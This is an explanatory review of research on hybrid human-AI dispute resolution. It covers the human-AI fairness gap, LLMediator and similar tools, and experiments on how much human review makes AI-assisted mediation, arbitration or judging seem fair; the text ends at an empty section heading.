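# Human oversight and hybrid human-AI mediation: effects on whether disputants accept the process and its outcome

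## What are hybrid human-AI dispute processes, and what counts as acceptance?

In a hybrid dispute process, an AI system and a human share the neutral's work. The neutral is the third person, such as a mediator, an arbitrator or a judge, who helps the two sides settle or decides between them. Software began to take on parts of that work in the mid-1990s, when online trade produced many small disputes between people who lived far apart. eBay built an early system that was partly automated. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, credit Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin with the term "fourth party" for technology that supports or replaces the human third party. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also write to the disputants, suggest trades and draft proposals. Most AI mediation still assists trained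 mediators rather than replacing them, according to *AI Mediation*, an overview from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School.

Much of the interest in hybrid processes comes from the finding that people tend to rate a human-run process as fairer than the same process run by a machine. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, call this difference the human-AI fairness gap. Adding a human might close the gap. Whether this works depends on how large a role that person has, whether the neutral or the parties make the final decision, and what researchers count as acceptance.

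### One dispute under four arrangements

*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated disputes with 4,061 participants from over 75 countries, provides an example written for experiments. A buyer orders a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller answers that the item matches the listing and that all sales are final. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can bargain over the refund, the two reviews and who, if anyone, apologises.

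Suppose first that a human mediator handles the case alone. The mediator reads the exchange, asks each side what matters most, and perhaps learns that the seller cares more about the review than the money. The seller could then give a partial refund in exchange for the buyer taking the review down.

If the same mediator uses an AI drafting tool, the buyer and seller still deal with a person, but software processes their messages and proposes the next reply. The mediator can send, rewrite or discard that reply.

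In another arrangement, the two parties chat with an AI mediator. It drafts a proposal, such as refunding the buyer half the price and deleting both reviews, and a human approves the draft before it goes out. The parties may never communicate with that person.

Finally, the AI mediator can work alone, and its proposal goes straight to the parties. As in the other three arrangements, the buyer can still say no.

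### Who has the last word

All of these are mediation because the buyer is free to refuse. The Singapore Convention, the United Nations convention on mediated settlements, defines mediation as a process with a mediator "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties". WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, which administers mediations and arbitrations, adds that the parties may abandon the process at any time after the first meeting. Once they sign a settlement, it is an enforceable contract.

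Arbitration also starts from an agreement between the parties, but they agree to let one or more private neutrals make a binding decision. As WIPO points out, a party cannot withdraw on its own. In court adjudication, a judge decides with the authority of the state and does not need the defendant's agreement. The legal theorist Lon Fuller, whom Chen and colleagues discuss, thought adjudication was distinctive because the affected party takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in its favour.

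A human reviewer's veto over the final text is worth more in arbitration than in mediation. If an AI arbitrator wrongly orders the seller to pay, the seller can do little about it unless a reviewer catches the mistake. In mediation the seller can reject a bad proposal without a reviewer, though a veto still helps a party who does not know that the offer is poor. A human mediator may be more useful earlier, while the parties are talking, because one of them may be giving in to pressure or may have misunderstood the other side, or the AI mediator's wording may favor one party. These problems are hard to notice from the finished proposal alone.

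### How much the human does

The human roles in a hybrid process form a rough scale. The smallest is sign-off, in which a human approves an AI-drafted proposal or decision and takes formal responsibility for it. Next is a reviewer who can change the draft, for example by raising the jersey refund from half to full. In co-led mediation, a human and an AI system both deal with the parties. For example, the AI system might take down each side's account by chat, and the human might join for the bargaining. At the top of the scale, a human mediator leads and uses AI for drafts, summaries or ideas.

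Research on judges and arbitrators has concentrated on human review of AI output. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) uses "hybrid" for a procedure in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation and keeps final authority. The human role is similar in the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, where a human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft awards. Neither involves a human helping two parties reach their own settlement.

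Each role on this scale is a formal position. Review intensity, meaning how thoroughly the human examines the case and the AI's output before approving it, can vary within any role. Human involvement is nominal when someone has a formal role but examines little and changes little or nothing. For example, a mediator may formally lead the process but only glance at each AI draft before sending it.

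An early published version of such a scale is LLMediator, a prototype for online dispute resolution. Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef (2023), in *LLMediator*, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and tried it on invented disputes, among them one between a buyer and a seller over a camera that broke in the post. It has three functions:

- Rewording parties' messages. The software scans a message for inflammatory words, and GPT-4 offers a calmer version. The sender chooses whether to send the original, the new version or an edited one.
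- Drafting for the mediator. At the press of a button, GPT-4 takes the ten latest messages, along with any instruction from the mediator (to ask about the packaging, for example), and produces a reply that the mediator can edit before sending.
- Intervening alone. The software produces a message in the same way and sends it directly to the parties. Westermann and colleagues offered this only as an experiment that would need considerable study before anyone deployed it.

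Drafting corresponds to a process that a human leads with AI help, and intervening alone corresponds to one without a human neutral. Rewording instead assists the disputants themselves and could accompany any kind of mediator. The prototype has no function for sign-off on a finished proposal or for co-leading, so it covers the ends of the scale better than the middle.

In one draft for the camera dispute, GPT-4 wrote that part of the responsibility lay in packing the item safely, which Westermann and colleagues observe could look like taking one party's side. A human mediator working from drafts can delete the sentence before the parties see it. If the software intervenes alone, both parties read it, and their right to reject a settlement does not undo any effect it had on the bargaining.

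The work can also be split within a single intervention. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) separates choosing the type of intervention, such as calming the exchange or asking for more information, from writing the message. People chose the type of intervention for 50 invented disputes, and then both people and a language model wrote messages to match. Evaluators who did not know who wrote each message rated the model's as equal or better in 84% of cases. The evaluators were observers without mediation experience, and no disputant received the messages, so the result concerns the quality of the text. It does suggest a workable hybrid in which a human decides what kind of help the parties need and the software writes the messages.

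### What studies measure

"Acceptance" here means entering a process, agreeing to its proposal or complying with its outcome, or intending to do any of these. Studies often measure people's opinions of the process or the neutral instead, which are distinct from acceptance but may lead to it.

| Outcome | What it captures | In the jersey dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived procedural fairness | How fair people judge the way a decision or settlement came about, apart from its content | Did the seller get a proper chance to explain the listing? |
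| Perceived legitimacy | Whether people think this neutral or institution has the right to handle the case | Should an AI system be dealing with this quarrel at all? |
| Trust in the neutral | Whether people believe the neutral to be competent, honest and even-handed | Would the buyer tell the mediator, in confidence, that half the money would do? |
| Willingness to enter | Whether people agree to use the process | Would the seller start a session with an AI mediator? |
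| Willingness to settle | Whether people agree to a proposal | Does the seller take the deal or walk away? |
| Compliance | Whether people do what the settlement or ruling requires | Does the refund arrive, and does the review come down? |

Research gives reason to expect some of these to be correlated. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen and colleagues review earlier psychological research and report that litigants who believe they received procedural justice are more likely to recognise a tribunal's authority and accept its ruling. Hale and colleagues conclude from negotiation research that people's feelings about an agreement and the other party are a better predictor of whether they follow through than the agreement's objective value. They therefore ask participants about the outcome, the fairness of the process, their feelings about themselves and their relationship with the other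 side, separately from the points each side scored.

But each outcome has its own causes. A seller can find the mediation fair and still refuse to settle because the refund would cost more than the bad review. A tired buyer may settle even though the process seemed unfair. In arbitration or court, compliance can be high simply because the loser expects enforcement. People decide whether to enter before they experience the process, so that decision may rest on their general beliefs about AI, whereas a fairness rating at the end can also reflect how the neutral behaved.

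In an experiment with the jersey dispute, an AI mediator calmed the sellers, but there was no firm evidence that it made a settlement more likely. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play the seller against a buyer played by a language model. Some had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online without professional training, and some had none. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the AI mediator stepped in, but did not fall significantly after the human mediator did. Somebody walked away in 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, and differences of that size could easily be chance (p = .53).

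Distrust of AI can even help produce a settlement. The Program on Negotiation describes a real dispute over a terminated lease, in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor refused to pay more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure, kept it secret, and got both sides to agree to accept it if they stayed deadlocked. They resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000, without knowing that ChatGPT's figure was $275,000. The Program on Negotiation thinks they settled because they wanted to avoid leaving the matter to a chatbot. This is one anecdote, and the fallback made the process partly resemble arbitration, so any unseen binding number might have worked as well. Still, the settlement was probably a sign of distrust in AI rather than confidence in it.

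Trust in the mediator and confidence in the outcome also need separate questions, because a disputant could trust the mediator but expect nothing from the other party. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports a study in which 38 students prepared for a simulated roommate conflict by talking with an AI or a human mediator. The students rated their trust in the mediator on one item and their confidence in a good outcome for everyone on another.

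### Observers, participants and parties

Much of the evidence on fairness comes from vignette experiments, in which people rate a short written scenario whose details the researchers vary at random. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen and colleagues used cases about a consumer refund, bail or a criminal sentence. They varied whether a human or an algorithm decided the case, whether the affected person got a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. Because participants are randomly assigned a version, a difference in average ratings between two versions is evidence that the changed detail affected the ratings. The method is cheap enough for samples of thousands, and it can test procedures that no court has adopted.

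The participants, however, are observers. Someone observing the jersey dispute has no money at stake and has not received an insulting review. Observers also learn about the procedure from the scenario, which can specify exactly how carefully a human checked the algorithm's work, while parties to a real dispute know only what the institution discloses and what they can see in the conversation. Observers lose nothing by rating, whereas a party who accepts a proposal gives up the chance of a better one.

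Researchers have seldom checked answers to hypothetical scenarios against real behaviour, and the checks do not all agree. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto made one such check in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. The best-performing survey design asked respondents to compare two immigrants side by side, and its estimates came within about two percentage points, on average, of the effects in real behaviour. This supports using hypothetical scenarios to study judgements about other people, but it is weaker support for using them to predict whether a seller will agree to give up money when a machine suggests it.

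Simulated disputes come closer, because participants bargain for themselves and can walk away. An early study, *Can Computers Be Fair?* (Sela, 2018), compared disputants' experiences of procedural justice in online mediation and arbitration run by software or by humans. The stakes are usually small, though. Hale and Gratch offered sellers a bonus of up to $3, which they lost if the dispute ended without a deal. The researchers also assigned the mediator, so sellers could refuse a settlement but could not choose between a human mediator and an AI one. The study therefore cannot show which process people would have agreed to enter.

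## Why do people rate fully automated dispute processes as less fair?

Observers reading a scenario tend to rate a machine's process about half a point less fair than a human's on a seven-point scale. Several research teams have found this gap, but its cause is less certain. The cause matters for hybrid processes because adding a human can close the gap only if the human supplies what people think the machine lacks. For example, someone who doubts that a machine considered the whole case has little reason to be reassured by a brief human review.

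### Why people care about procedure

Psychologists who study fairness first looked at how people react to unequal shares. They later found that how a decision is made can matter as much as what each side gets. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen and colleagues review this research on procedural justice and identify voice and justification as two elements relevant to AI judges.

Voice is the chance to tell one's side of the story. A party who speaks may change the decision, but people also rate a procedure as fairer when they can speak even though their views have little effect on the result. The usual explanation is that inviting a party to speak treats them as a member of the community whose view counts. This only works if the party feels heard, so a sham hearing does not help.

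Losers ask for a decision to be justified more often than winners do, and good reasons help persuade them that the decision-maker was impartial. Specific explanations work better than general ones.

Most of this research concerns human decision-makers and might not apply to machines. Disputants could see little point in explaining their side to software that cannot understand them. Reasons can also show that a human decision-maker did not act on a personal grudge, but a machine has no grudges to rule out. On the other hand, people often apply social habits to computers. For instance, they rate a computer more gently when they enter the rating on that same computer.

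### The experiments that named the gap

In September 2020 Chen and colleagues recruited 1,710 US adults, sampled to resemble the national population. Each read one story about a 25-year-old called John Smith, who faced one of three decisions:

- **Refund.** John buys a $2,500 camera online and finds what looks like a smudge on the lens. The retailer refuses a refund, and the terms of purchase send the dispute to arbitration. The decision depends on whether the lens has a smudge and whether it discolours the photos.
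- **Bail.** Police find four pounds of marijuana in John's car. The decision depends on whether he is likely to flee or offend again before his trial.
- **Sentence.** John waves a gun during a bank robbery, and the teller dies of a heart attack. He pleads guilty to manslaughter, which carries five to fifteen years. The law asks for a judgement about the crime, his history and the stress he was under.

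John loses every time. He gets no refund, no bail and the maximum sentence.

The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In the versions with a hearing before an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Interpretable decisions followed a flowchart that anyone could retrace, while the others were too complex to describe in simple terms.

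Readers then rated their agreement that the procedure was fair on a scale from 1 to 7. Across all the stories, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. The averages below are calculated from Chen and colleagues' regression estimates, with rounding.

| Case | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

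The gap looks wider where more is at stake, but the differences in its size across the three cases could easily be due to chance. The type of case affected the ratings more than the type of decision-maker did. Readers thought an algorithm deciding bail was fairer than a human arbitrator deciding a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may see private arbitration as less fair than a public court. Readers may also have rated the arbitration lower because the retailer's terms left John no other option. A human neutral does not guarantee a good fairness rating, and the refund case is the closest of the three to the disputes that online mediation handles.

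A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story. It had 5,086 participants, and the gap was 0.58. Other researchers have since found similar results. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports lower ratings for AI judges on both procedural fairness and interactional fairness, which concerns how the decision-maker treats people. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked about school admissions, predictive policing and refugee placement, and fully machine-based decisions received the lowest fairness scores.

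### Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness

Chen and colleagues also asked readers how often the decision-maker would be correct, whether it considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel that he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments. They then used mediation analysis, a statistical technique unrelated to dispute mediation, to estimate how much of the gap in the bail experiment each belief accounted for.

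Accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the fairness gap, thoroughness for 27.3%, understanding for 12.0%, and voice for only 2.0%. People seem to rate the algorithm as less fair mainly because they expect it to do the job worse, even though the story described it as having "a very high degree of accuracy". An institution therefore probably cannot close the gap just by announcing that its system is accurate.

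Having a hearing raised the fairness ratings in both experiments, which suggests that people do care about being heard. Voice probably explains so little of the gap because readers thought John had much the same chance to speak whether a human or an algorithm was deciding.

Observers may also underrate voice, because they had to guess how John would feel about his opportunity to speak and had not been ignored or misunderstood themselves. A party who has just spent ten minutes explaining a grievance to a machine might care much more about being understood.

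The percentages call for caution because they depend on an assumption nobody can check, that once the analysis adjusts for readers' trust in legal authorities, nothing else influences both their beliefs about the decision-maker and their fairness ratings. But a reader who dislikes the idea of a robot judge might give it low marks on every question, in which case doubts about accuracy would result from the dislike rather than cause it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also found that beliefs about accuracy partly explained the fairness scores in their study, but that does not remove the problem.

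Even if we simply add the four percentages, about 29% of the gap remains unexplained. Chen and colleagues did not ask whether anyone would be held responsible for a mistake or whether John could appeal, so either could explain part of the rest.

### Can a better procedure close the gap without a human?

In the bail experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.30. Both raised ratings of the human judge about as much as ratings of the algorithm, so most of the gap in perceived fairness remains when a human and an algorithm offer the same procedure.

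The gap closes when only the algorithm offers a hearing and an interpretable decision. The two improvements add up to about 0.58, which is the size of the gap, and readers rated an algorithm with both about as fair as a human with neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. It is most relevant where the human process offers little, such as when an arbitrator decides small claims from the documents alone. A party who could otherwise talk to a human neutral gains nothing from it.

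Giving reasons may work better, because it seems to help automated decisions more than human ones. Henning and Langenbach surveyed 4,250 people in Germany for *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024), a working paper later published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* (2026). Everyone read three cases about administrative decisions rather than disputes. An asylum seeker wanted to move to a centre near his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place close to home, and a graduate applied for a master's course. The official notice either carried a human signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

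The notices also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, for example, the mother received one of these:

- a refusal with no reasons
- a statement that the authority had followed the applicable regulations
- the general rule for allocating places
- the general rule, plus the cause of her refusal, which was that the centres she had chosen were full
- the general rule, plus what would have changed the result, which was choosing centres further away.

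Henning and Langenbach averaged readers' ratings of how fair the decision was and how fairly the authority treated the applicant. In the three versions without individual reasons, automated notices scored at least 0.47 lower than signed ones on a seven-point scale. The gap fell to 0.17 when the notice gave the cause and to 0.21 when it described what would have changed the result. For the master's course, these gaps were only 0.06 and 0.08, respectively. For the daycare place, the gap was still 0.26 when the mother learned the cause.

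Individual reasons that explained the cause raised ratings by about 0.8 for signed notices and 1.2 for automated ones. By the paper's estimates, an automated notice that explained the cause scored about 0.6 higher than a signed notice with no reasons. Citing only the regulations raised ratings slightly but did not narrow the gap between the two kinds of notice.

Reasons narrowed the gap and interpretability did not, most likely because John's readers never saw a reason. They learned only that someone could work out how each factor had counted. The daycare notice gave the mother information about her own application, which is evidence that the system had examined it. This explanation fits the finding that people doubt a machine's thoroughness.

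It is less clear how well this would work in a dispute. The daycare notice had no opposing side, and its reason, that the centre was full, was hard to dispute. A seller who reads that the packaging was inadequate may disagree, so giving the reason could start a new argument.

### When the gap grows, shrinks or vanishes

People are more open to AI in some disputes than in others. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* (Fujita and Watamura, 2026) asked 1,384 people in Japan whether AI or a human should judge each of 46 one-sentence disputes. Answers ran from 1 (definitely AI) to 4 (definitely human), with no neutral option. The disputes fell into two groups, institutional (such as patent infringement, data leaks and broken contracts) and interpersonal (such as divorce, custody and violence).

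The preference for a human was stronger in interpersonal disputes than in institutional ones, with average scores of 2.89 and 2.65. A dispute over an online purchase that never arrived scored 2.54, close to the middle of the scale, and a divorce scored 3.06. People who wanted a human for one group of disputes also tended to want one for the other, so general attitudes matter as well as the type of dispute.

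A follow-up with 596 people added a neutral answer, at 3 on a five-point scale. Interpersonal disputes averaged 3.12, slightly towards a human, and institutional disputes averaged 2.67, towards AI. Fujita and Watamura describe both averages as above the midpoint, but they use 2.5, the midpoint of the earlier scale. Measured against the new neutral point of 3, these participants preferred AI for institutional disputes. They were a selected group, since the researchers excluded 67% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. Participants in both studies were asked who should judge, rather than how fair the process is.

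The follow-up also told participants to think of the disputes as either emotional or calm and factual. For common types of dispute, the emotional description strengthened women's preference for a human and moved men slightly towards AI. This result is fragile, because it disappeared when the researchers included people who had failed only the comprehension questions.

Emotion also mattered in two US experiments with 1,822 people, reported in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022). Participants imagined their own divorce, which made them more than observers, though nothing was really at stake. The divorce was simple, technically complicated (for example, by a mortgage and an inheritance), or emotionally complicated (for example, by a partner's mental health problems). Participants rated either a human or an algorithmic judge on fairness, bias, trustworthiness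 and predictability, and the researchers combined these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 9.

Trust in the human judge was about 6.6 and trust in the algorithm about 5.7 in both experiments. Trust in the algorithm fell further when the divorce was emotionally complicated, but not when it was technically complicated. In the second experiment, trust in the human judge fell with both kinds of complication, so the gap narrowed when the divorce was technically complicated. Complexity had a small overall effect on the gap in both experiments.

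The difference was much larger for willingness to go to court. On a scale from 1 to 11, participants rated their willingness to submit the case at about 8.3 with a human judge and 5.5 with an algorithm, even though they expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper. Emotional complexity did not reliably change this gap. Fairness and trust ratings may therefore understate how many people would refuse to enter an automated process.

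Emotional cases may be harder for AI partly because people discount its empathy. Ioku (2025), in *法とAI の心理学* ("The Psychology of Law and AI"), reports that people rated the same empathic remarks as more empathic when they came from a human judge than from an AI judge. Better wording alone may therefore not make an AI judge seem as empathic as a human one.

The gap also depends on which task the AI does. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, asked 296 people in Lithuania how much automation would produce the fairest outcome at each of four stages of a judge's work. They favoured an intermediate level for gathering information, with the computer collecting and filtering material and highlighting what is relevant for the judge. They wanted less automation for analysing the information, choosing a decision and carrying it out. Legal professionals wanted even less than other people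 at the last stage. In a dispute over an online purchase, this would mean software could find the listing, order and messages, but a person should decide what they show.

People's willingness to let machines collect facts is slightly at odds with the finding on thoroughness, which suggests they think machines overlook relevant facts. Perhaps they doubt how a machine weighs the facts once it has them. Or they may think that a judge with a search tool is more thorough than either alone.

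At least one experiment did not find this gap. *Artificial fairness?*, a 2021 study of police decisions, found no overall difference in how unbiased people thought a decision was when an algorithm was involved, though the comparison varied between the two policing scenarios. Participants were still judging an officer's decision, so the result is weak evidence about a process with no human in it. A successful outcome made people see less bias, whether or not an algorithm was involved. In the experiments about John Smith, he lost in every story, so they cannot show whether the gap would be as large if he had won.

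### Six explanations and what each predicts

These findings leave several explanations open. Each leads to a different prediction about which human role would close the gap.

| Explanation | What people think the machine lacks | A human should help by | A human should help little by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reliable answers | Catching and correcting errors | Approving a draft without the skill or power to change it |
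| Thoroughness | Attention to the whole case | Reading the full file | Reviewing it briefly |
| Accountability | Someone who answers for a bad result | Signing and taking responsibility | Checking carefully but anonymously, with no responsibility |
| Dignity | Respect for the party as a person | Making the decision personally | Endorsing what a machine has in effect decided |
| Being heard | A listener who understands | Meeting the parties and listening | Reviewing the draft without meeting them |
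| Recourse | A way to challenge the result | Hearing an appeal afterwards | Approving the result in advance, with no appeal |

Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness are the explanations with the most direct support, which comes from the bail experiment. They also imply that a human may be unnecessary. If people believed that an algorithm made fewer mistakes than a judge, the part of the gap caused by doubts about accuracy should shrink or even reverse. Giving individual reasons for each decision could do the same for the part caused by doubts about thoroughness.

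If the dignity explanation is right, technical improvements alone are much less likely to solve the problem. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen and colleagues discuss, argues that legal procedure respects people by treating them "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". On a strict reading, a machine that merely computes cannot do this, however accurate it is. Automated notices that gave individual reasons did nearly as well as signed ones with no human involved, which counts somewhat against the strict reading. But a reason that addresses someone's own situation could also seem respectful, so the result does not distinguish the dignity explanation from the thoroughness explanation.

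The evidence that being heard explains the gap is weak, mainly because of the 2% figure for voice. But the 12% figure for understanding and the lower ratings for an AI judge's empathy suggest that it plays some part. If so, the human should be present while the parties are talking, because a reviewer who sees only the finished draft is too late to help them feel heard.

The German notices provide some evidence that accountability matters. When the notice gave no reasons, replacing a statement about automation with a signature produced a gap of more than half a point. But the signature told readers both that a person had made the decision and that a person would answer for it. A proper test would separate the two by having a machine decide and a human sign. A test of recourse would keep the first decision fully automated and offer only some people an appeal to a human.

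More than one explanation may be right, and they can be hard to separate. People who see a reviewer's signature may assume that the reviewer read the file, so the signature could ease their doubts about thoroughness even if the reviewer didn't read it. To test the explanations against each other, researchers therefore need to tell participants exactly how much the reviewer did. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) did this in their experiments on hybrid procedures.

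## Does a human reviewer remove the fairness gap, and how thorough must the review be?

In most experiments, giving a human the final say removes all or most of the human-AI fairness gap. In a few, however, people rated a human working with AI below a human working alone. Researchers disagree about whether a thorough review helps more than a quick one. All of this evidence comes from people who answered online questions about hypothetical decisions, and none of it concerns mediated settlements.

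### A brief look by a judge

For *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 7,651 participants. They used the same three types of decision as the stories about John Smith, which were criminal sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants rated a decision by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority.

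The research also varied how carefully the judge worked. An earlier seminar summary from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) describes an experiment with over 4,800 observations and five versions of the court. In one, the algorithm decided alone. In the other four, a judge did either a thorough or a brief review, with or without the algorithm's help. The brief review without the algorithm was a useful control, because otherwise a low rating for a brief review of AI output might only show that people dislike hasty judges.

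As in the earlier research, people rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the review was minimal. In arbitration, this would mean that an award drafted by AI and skimmed by an arbitrator would seem about as fair as one the arbitrator reached alone. Chen and colleagues see a risk of human-washing, where nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

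The paper's abstract gives no ratings or effect sizes, so the eliminated gap could be an exact tie or a difference too small for the experiments to detect. Given the number of participants, any undetected difference in the full sample was probably small.

A reviewed algorithm could also match the human process and still seem unfair. In John Smith's refund case, readers on average rated even the human arbitrator slightly below the midpoint of the fairness scale.

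### Which people the reviewer reassures

Chen and colleagues (2026) report that the hybrid procedure closed the fairness gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. According to the earlier summary, the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White participants, so the procedure may have had less of a gap to close among Black liberals, even though it did not fully close it.

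An experiment that reported results separately for Black, Hispanic and White participants shows a similar pattern. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, recruited 1,800 US adults, about a third from each racial or ethnic group, half for a bail case and half for a sentencing case. Participants read about a judge who relied on expertise alone, one who consulted an AI tool but also used expertise, or one who relied fully on the tool. The table gives their average ratings of procedural justice on a 1 to 5 scale.

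| Participants and case | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | Full reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, bail | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.15 |
| White, sentence | 3.41 | 3.37 | 3.21 |
| Hispanic, bail | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.21 |
| Hispanic, sentence | 3.44 | 3.37 | 3.09 |
| Black, bail | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.09 |
| Black, sentence | 3.59 | 3.32 | 3.49 |

White and Hispanic participants rated the judge who combined expertise with AI almost as highly as the judge who used expertise alone. Black participants rated the combination lower than expertise alone, by 0.12 for bail and 0.27 for sentencing. For sentencing, they rated it even lower than full reliance on AI. Each average comes from only about 100 people, so any one average could easily be off by a tenth of a point. Still, the interaction between race, type of case and use of AI is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001).

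For the judge who combined AI with expertise, these averages do not support Fine and colleagues' conclusion that Black participants saw more fairness in AI-augmented decisions than other participants did. Black participants gave higher ratings overall mainly because they rated the judge without AI highly in both cases and the judge who relied fully on AI highly in sentencing.

One possible reason is that a human reviewer reassures only people who trust the reviewer. A judge who is free to follow or ignore an algorithm can use that freedom unfairly. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) discusses this risk and cites work by Green and Chen on bail, in which people were more likely to depart from an algorithm's recommendation in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants. It also cites an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred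 red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested few Black people worked in the police department.

But distrust of judges does not explain Fine and colleagues' results well, because Black participants rated the judge without AI higher than anyone else did. They seem to have objected to the combination of judge and AI. Neither this experiment nor the 2026 abstract explains this objection, or why the remaining gap appears among Black liberals.

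### What a thorough review adds

The main evidence that people care how thorough the human review is comes from an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach. Its cases were administrative decisions rather than disputes: where a police force sends officers, whom a school board admits and where an immigration office places refugees. Each decision depended on a prediction, such as the risk of violent crime in an area, an applicant's chance of graduating or a refugee's chance of finding work.

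The 1,598 participants were US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read about all three settings, but always with the same one of four procedures:

- Human alone: an official analyses the material in depth and decides.
- High involvement: an algorithm assesses the case, and the official always carries out a separate analysis before deciding.
- Low involvement: the decision usually rests on the algorithm alone. The official has the final say but analyses only some of the cases.
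- Machine alone: the algorithm assesses the case and decides, and no human can override it.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome of any case. The last column of the table, calculated from the average ratings, shows how far low human involvement moved ratings from the machine's level towards the human's.

| Setting | Human alone | High involvement | Low involvement | Machine alone | Share of gap closed by low involvement |
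|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 | Almost no gap to close |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 | 36% |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 79% |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 80% |

Across all three settings, the human-only procedure scored 0.25 points higher than the machine alone. Low human involvement closed 0.20 points of that gap, or 80%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance (p = .168). High involvement scored 0.56 points above the machine alone and 0.31 above the human alone. People preferred a full human analysis combined with an algorithm to either one by itself.

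The 80% figure overstates how well low involvement worked. In policing, people thought a human officer was no fairer than a machine, so there was no gap to close. Low involvement still scored 0.24 above the machine there, which raised the overall average. In the other two settings combined, it closed only about 53% of the gap. The gap was widest in school admissions, where low involvement scored 0.29 below the human board, a statistically significant difference (p = .004). Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that the school decision was also the only one made by a group, which may have raised the rating of the human procedure.

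All the differences are small. As correlations, the reliable ones in the combined results range from about .04 (low involvement versus the machine) to .16 (high involvement versus the machine). The largest corresponds to only about 2% of the variation in the ratings. Every average, including the machine's, is above the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant thought all four procedures were at least somewhat fair. Ratings might have been lower if people had read about someone who lost, as in the stories about John Smith.

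The evidence that high involvement scores higher than low involvement is stronger than the evidence that low involvement scores the same as a human alone. High involvement scored reliably higher than low involvement in each of the three settings. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach calculate that groups of about 400 people are large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.27 or more. Their calculation ignores the extra precision from collecting three ratings per person, but it suggests that the experiment could have missed a difference of about a tenth of a point in favor of a human alone over low involvement.

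The extra fairness also takes a lot of work. Under high involvement, the official does everything that a human-only process requires and considers the algorithm's assessment as well. An institution that adopted AI to save time would save little or none. Low involvement saves time, but only because most people's cases get no human analysis.

### Accuracy explains the bonus but not the penalty

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked people to rate how accurate each procedure's predictions would be, again from 1 to 7. High involvement scored 5.20, low involvement 5.01, the human alone 4.90 and the machine alone 4.83. The difference between the human and the machine could easily be due to chance (p = .223). People rated the machine about as accurate as the human, but less fair.

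A mediation analysis, the statistical technique that Chen and colleagues used in 2022, supports the same conclusion. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for a considerable part of the advantage of high involvement over the human alone, but for no detectable part of the machine's disadvantage. In the 2022 bail experiment, by contrast, doubts about accuracy were the largest measured explanation of the gap.

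The difference may be due to the type of task. Predicting which applicants will graduate is a statistical problem, and people may accept that software is good at those. The bail story also involved a prediction, but it included a court, a defendant and arguments about that person.

When the analysis compared procedures that people thought equally accurate, low human involvement scored below the human alone, although the evidence is weak (p = .067). People may have disliked the limited human role but given the procedure credit for the algorithm's accuracy, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out. If so, light review would do worse with an AI system that people think is unreliable, because they would still dislike the limited human role but would no longer see a gain in accuracy to offset this.

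### When people know only that a human decides

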